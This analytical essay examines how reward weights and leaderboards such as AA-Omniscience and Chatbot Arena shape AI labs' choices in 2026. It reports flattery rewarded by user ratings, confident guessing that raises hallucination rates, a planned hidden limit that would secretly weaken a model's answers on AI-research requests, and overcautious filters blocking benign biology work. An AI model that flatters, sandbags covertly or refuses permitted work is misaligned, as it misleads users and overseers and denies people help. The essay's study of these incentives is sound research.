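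Some invented numbers show how this could happen in a weighted average. Suppose a candid response scores 0.6 on both the original reward and user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.4 on the original reward and 0.9 on user ratings. If user ratings have weight w, the candid response's total is always 0.6, and the flattering one's is 0.4 + 0.5w. The flattering response scores higher overall once w passes 40%, even though its score on the original reward is still 0.2 lower. Below 40%, adding user ratings narrows the candid response's lead without reversing it, so several small changes could each look harmless.

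OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and didn't publish the weights or test results for each change separately. Its checks before release also missed the problem. OpenAI said its offline evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The user trials would have been a poor safeguard against flattery, since they relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward.

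## What laboratories have done in response to scores

A developer can respond to a leaderboard without using its questions or scoring rule in training. If a low rank loses customers, the developer has a reason to put more of its researchers' time into whatever raises the rank and less into everything else. Economists have studied the same problem in employees. Test results published since late 2025 allow a rough check of whether laboratories behave as their theory predicts.

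### The Holmström–Milgrom model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employee with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills tested. Some might also cheat. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving students the answers to a statewide test.

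In a simple version of the model, the employee puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into another, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer benefits from both but can measure only the first, with some error, and pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit of measured performance. The employee works on the first task until one more unit of effort would cost α, and on the second, which earns nothing extra, only until more effort would become unpleasant.

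Holmstrom and Milgrom calculate the best α for the employer:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the employer's benefits from one more unit of effort on each task, r is the employee's aversion to risk, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how much each extra unit of effort on a task raises the cost of further effort on that task, and C₁₂ measures how much it raises the cost of further effort on the other task. Each extra unit of effort on the first task displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units on the second.

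With perfect measurement, σ² is 0 and the denominator is 1. Suppose the two tasks are equally valuable, so that B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If each unit of effort on the first task displaces 0.6 units on the second, the best α is 0.4, which means the employer should pay for the measured work at less than half its value. If each unit displaces a whole unit, the best α is 0.

The paper's first proposition takes this further. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time, but can't measure the builder's attention to detail. If a job done with no attention to detail is worthless, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The result assumes that people will willingly put in some effort for a fixed wage and divide that effort as the employer asks. Any bonus would draw all of it into finishing on time.

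With AI models, the developer is like the employee, and the buyers who consult a leaderboard are like the employer. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, it similarly warned that benchmarks that don't penalise wrong answers give laboratories an incentive to train models that attempt every question.

The comparison isn't exact. In the model, the unmeasured task is neglected because it competes for effort, but abstaining also lowers measured accuracy directly. Work on hallucination might also improve accuracy, in which case C₁₂ is negative and rewarding accuracy encourages both. Also, no single buyer sets α. An operator who wants more caution can measure it or give less weight to the tests that compete with it.

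Artificial Analysis added the non-hallucination rate to its Intelligence Index in January 2026. If laboratories respond to the index, hallucination rates should have fallen since then. Laboratories should also neglect refusals of dangerous requests, because the index still doesn't measure them.

### AA-Omniscience results since November 2025

The table covers three laboratories. A tilde marks a figure calculated from the other published numbers, and a dash marks a missing figure.

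| Laboratory | Model | Results from | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | January 2026 | 54% | 88% | 13 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Spring 2026 | 55% | ~49% | 33 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Autumn 2026 (v1.1) | ~59% | 11% | 54 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Autumn 2026 (v1.1) | – | 4% | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57% | ~86% | 20 |
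| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | ~59% | 92% | ~21 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | ~63% | 51% | 44 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 43% | 58% | 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | – | ~36% | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | – | 50% | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 65.4% | 63.6% | ~43 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 43 |

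Google's change is the largest. Gemini 3 Pro came out within days of the benchmark, too early for the benchmark to have influenced it. It had the highest net score in January, but *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* pointed out that high hallucination rates were lowering the scores of many of the most accurate models. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash was no better, and TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91%. By spring, results for the test by Jackson and colleagues showed that Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro, with a little over half its hallucination rate. The two Gemini 4 models then had rates of 11% and 4%.

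OpenAI's rate rose before it fell. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* noted that GPT-5.5 knew more than its peers but admitted ignorance less often. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was even higher. GPT-6 Astra then cut the rate from 92% to 51% while gaining 4 points of accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

Anthropic's models, by contrast, became less cautious for most of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8 but answered more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, compared with 87.8% for Opus 5, and its hallucination rate was 9 points higher than Fable 5's. The newer Opus 5.5 seems to be more cautious than Fable 5.1. Its net score of 48 on version 1.1 and accuracy of at most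 66% imply a hallucination rate of at most about 53%, compared with about 69% for Fable 5.1 on the same questions.

Other laboratories reached low rates earlier. In the spring results from Jackson and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, at 17%, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro had 25%. Neither was among the top three on net score.

Small differences between results from different months may mean very little. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 55% for Fable 5 at its June launch, which imply an accuracy of about 61%. By September, Artificial Analysis reported 65.4% and 63.6% for the same model. Something about the testing must have changed, perhaps the model's settings or the fallback model that answered blocked questions. The increases for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are more reliable because Artificial Analysis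 compared the two models in a single announcement in each case.

The new questions in version 1.1 probably don't explain Google's low hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions, which most models presumably got right. Removing a question that a model answered correctly doesn't change its number of wrong answers or abstentions, so its hallucination rate stays the same. Fable 5.1's rate differed by only about 4 points between the two versions.

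### Which changes the index rewarded

The weights of the Intelligence Index determine how much each of these changes affected the laboratory's score. The table uses the weights in force when each newer model came out.

| Change of model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Weights (accuracy, non-hallucination) | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | About the same | −39 points | 6.25%, 6.25% | About +2.4 |
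| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | +7 points | +14 points | 8%, 4% | 0 |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | +1.8 points | +9 points | 8%, 4% | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | +4 points | −41 points | 10%, 5% | About +2.4 |

Google's and OpenAI's changes are consistent with the companies responding to the index. GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, scoring 6 points more overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. About two-fifths of that gain came from AA-Omniscience, and without that part of the gain Astra would not have tied for first.

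The timing fits less well for OpenAI. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both had very high hallucination rates, even though they came out after the index began to reward low ones. Training a large model takes months, so a delay until September is plausible. But OpenAI had been arguing since September 2025 that developers should reward abstention, so it may have acted on its own research.

Anthropic's changes don't look like attempts to raise this part of the index. Opus 5's extra guessing cancelled out its gain in accuracy, and Fable 5.1 would have scored slightly higher if it had kept its predecessor's results on both measures. But Fable 5.1 gained 4 points overall, so a developer that cared only about the total could reasonably have ignored such a small loss.

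Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions than Fable 5, so its net score was unchanged. For a user who loses three times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, Fable 5 scores about −1 and Fable 5.1 about −4.

There is little sign that laboratories trained on the benchmark's published questions. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, it compared the scores of 86 models on public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and the models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If many developers had trained their models on the published answers, the public scores should have been higher. The comparison doesn't rule out that laboratories trained models to abstain on similar questions, which would raise both scores equally.

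Such training would not necessarily be bad if the caution carried over to other work, and there is some evidence that this happened with OpenAI's models. On Harvey LAB-AA, the test of legal work, GPT-6.2 Astra had far fewer material hallucinations than Claude Fable 5.2. That test gives the models documents to work from, so it measures something different from recalling facts unaided.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the index. Successive models differ in size, training data and purpose as well as in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, for example, says Opus 5 has weaker factual knowledge than Fable 5 because the models differ in size. Google and OpenAI might also have reduced hallucinations because customers complained about them. To separate these causes, an outsider would need to know which candidate versions a laboratory compared before a release, how each one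 scored, and why the laboratory chose the one it released.

No laboratory seems to have published what it has done in response to composite scores. The closest statement is in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which says that outside evaluators' findings contribute to the company's launch decisions. The statement refers to tests for serious risks and gives no role to leaderboard ranks.

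### What laboratories report about abstention

According to the same system card, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer filters, on the public questions from AA-Omniscience and found that it abstained less often than Mythos 5, giving both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was 0.57, or 57 on the scale used above, which was slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the margin of error.

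Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a net score of only 43 in the same month. The public questions don't seem to be easier, so the gap may come from differences in grading, model settings, or the filters and fallback models that affect Fable. A reader who compared Anthropic's figure with another company's score from Artificial Analysis would overrate Anthropic's model.

Anthropic reports these results under honesty in its alignment chapter, not its capabilities chapter. The alignment chapter also shows why a single hallucination rate can't represent honesty in general. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to invent the contents of files or claim to have finished work that it hadn't. But it was more willing to write claims it knew to be false, such as that the moon landing was faked, when a developer instructed it to and it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic also reports that the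 model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

The company published these results even though they are unflattering. But system cards run to hundreds of pages, and few buyers are likely to read them.

Launch announcements have a much larger audience, and they emphasise different results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens by calling the model the most intelligent and best aligned in the world. Its first paragraph reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (abstract puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (hacking). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also begins with capability, describing improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and covers safety and alignment in a later section. This emphasis fits the idea that laboratories expect capability to sell their models,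 but product announcements generally tend to start with what is new.

### Tuning models for Chatbot Arena

More direct evidence that laboratories tune models for a leaderboard concerns votes on Chatbot Arena, not caution. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put the model in second place. The rating belonged to an unreleased experimental chat version that wrote long, enthusiastic replies with many emojis. When the Arena's operators added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

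Meta had labelled the version as experimental in its announcement. The Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. They published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and changed their policies. Meta denied training its models on test sets. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

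Later that April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the Arena had let some companies test several unreleased versions of their models privately and publish only the results they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the period before Llama 4's release.

Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if the versions are equally good. If 27 identical versions each get a rating with a random error, and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Votes gathered after release would gradually remove this advantage, but the launch announcement would already have used the inflated figure.

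Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open models together had received about 30%. Such data is valuable for training. In one experiment, a model trained on a mixture containing 70% Arena data won 49.9% of its comparisons on a related test, compared with 23.5% for a model trained without any. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the paper and defended private testing as a way for developers to learn which version people prefer.

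Pasch found that voters on the Arena rarely choose a refusal, so a developer who tuned a model for their votes would have a reason to make it refuse less. The Llama 4 episode and the paper show that companies will build and select models for a ranking they consider important, which makes the same behaviour plausible for other rankings. Neither shows that any laboratory reduced refusals to win votes.

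At least one company seems to have stopped prioritizing the Arena. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 was at or near the top of several capability tests, but *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that it was seventh on the Arena's text ranking and ninth on its web development ranking.

### Fable 5's filters after the launch

Safety filters test the other half of the prediction, that laboratories will neglect caution if it earns them no credit. Anthropic released Fable 5 with strict filters in June 2026, even though leading capability rankings gave no credit for them and some testers counted every refusal as a failure. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious, that they were stricter than ideal, and that this would frustrate some users.

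This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory. In the terms of the Holmström–Milgrom model, Anthropic did some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. The filters are also separate programs, so the company could add them without making the underlying model less capable. Holmström and Milgrom recommend a similar separation for employees, with one person doing the tasks that are easy to measure and someone else doing the others.

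The score penalty was also smaller than it might have been, because Artificial Analysis credited Fable 5 with its fallback model's answers. Fable 5 took first place on the index. It also led on AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed mainly to its accuracy. A laboratory that stood to lose first place because of its filters would have faced a harder decision.

Two months later Anthropic loosened the biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) says the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. It also says that users will see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and that doctors will get more help with clinical tasks.

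Anthropic says it intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and harmful research is often hard to distinguish from beneficial research. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril, for example, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A more precise filter would have taken weeks or months, so Anthropic used a broad one to release the model for other uses straight away.

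Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the filter should block, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the filter. It says it checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful requests and research with both beneficial and dangerous uses. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

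The announcement doesn't list benchmark scores among the reasons for the new filter, and they would have been a weak motive. With a fallback, the old filters had hardly lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA, so loosening them could add little to a blended score, though it could add much more to a score that counts refusals as failures. The announcement doesn't include how many harmful requests the old and new filters missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the new filter is only more precise or also less protective.

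Customers probably mattered more than scores, since losing a customer to a competitor hurts a laboratory much more directly than losing a fraction of an index point. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the filters' interventions as a major complaint from developers. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. After the September update, some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

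Anthropic changed another safeguard within days of the June launch, following public criticism. It had planned for Fable 5 to recognise requests about developing frontier AI models and limit its effectiveness on them without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, records that the company apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. If the limit had stayed hidden, testers would also have mistaken deliberately weakened answers for a lack of ability.

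Anthropic kept some restrictions despite pressure from users. It kept Fable 5's biology safeguards for Fable 5.1. It let the new model look for vulnerabilities in source code, but otherwise chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable. Anthropic accepted that the cybersecurity filters would still block some harmless work. These filters were less likely to do so than Fable 5's original filters, but more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

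Regulation gives laboratories another reason for caution that doesn't depend on rankings. Anthropic's compliance framework describes how it assesses and reduces serious risks under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company with these duties can't treat safety testing as optional just because a leaderboard doesn't count it. The system card doesn't indicate whether the filters would have been looser without those rules.

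Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first of 74 models on the Intelligence Index, with a score of 65 when the fallback is turned on. So keeping the filters hasn't kept Anthropic from ranking first on a leaderboard that counts the fallback model's answers.
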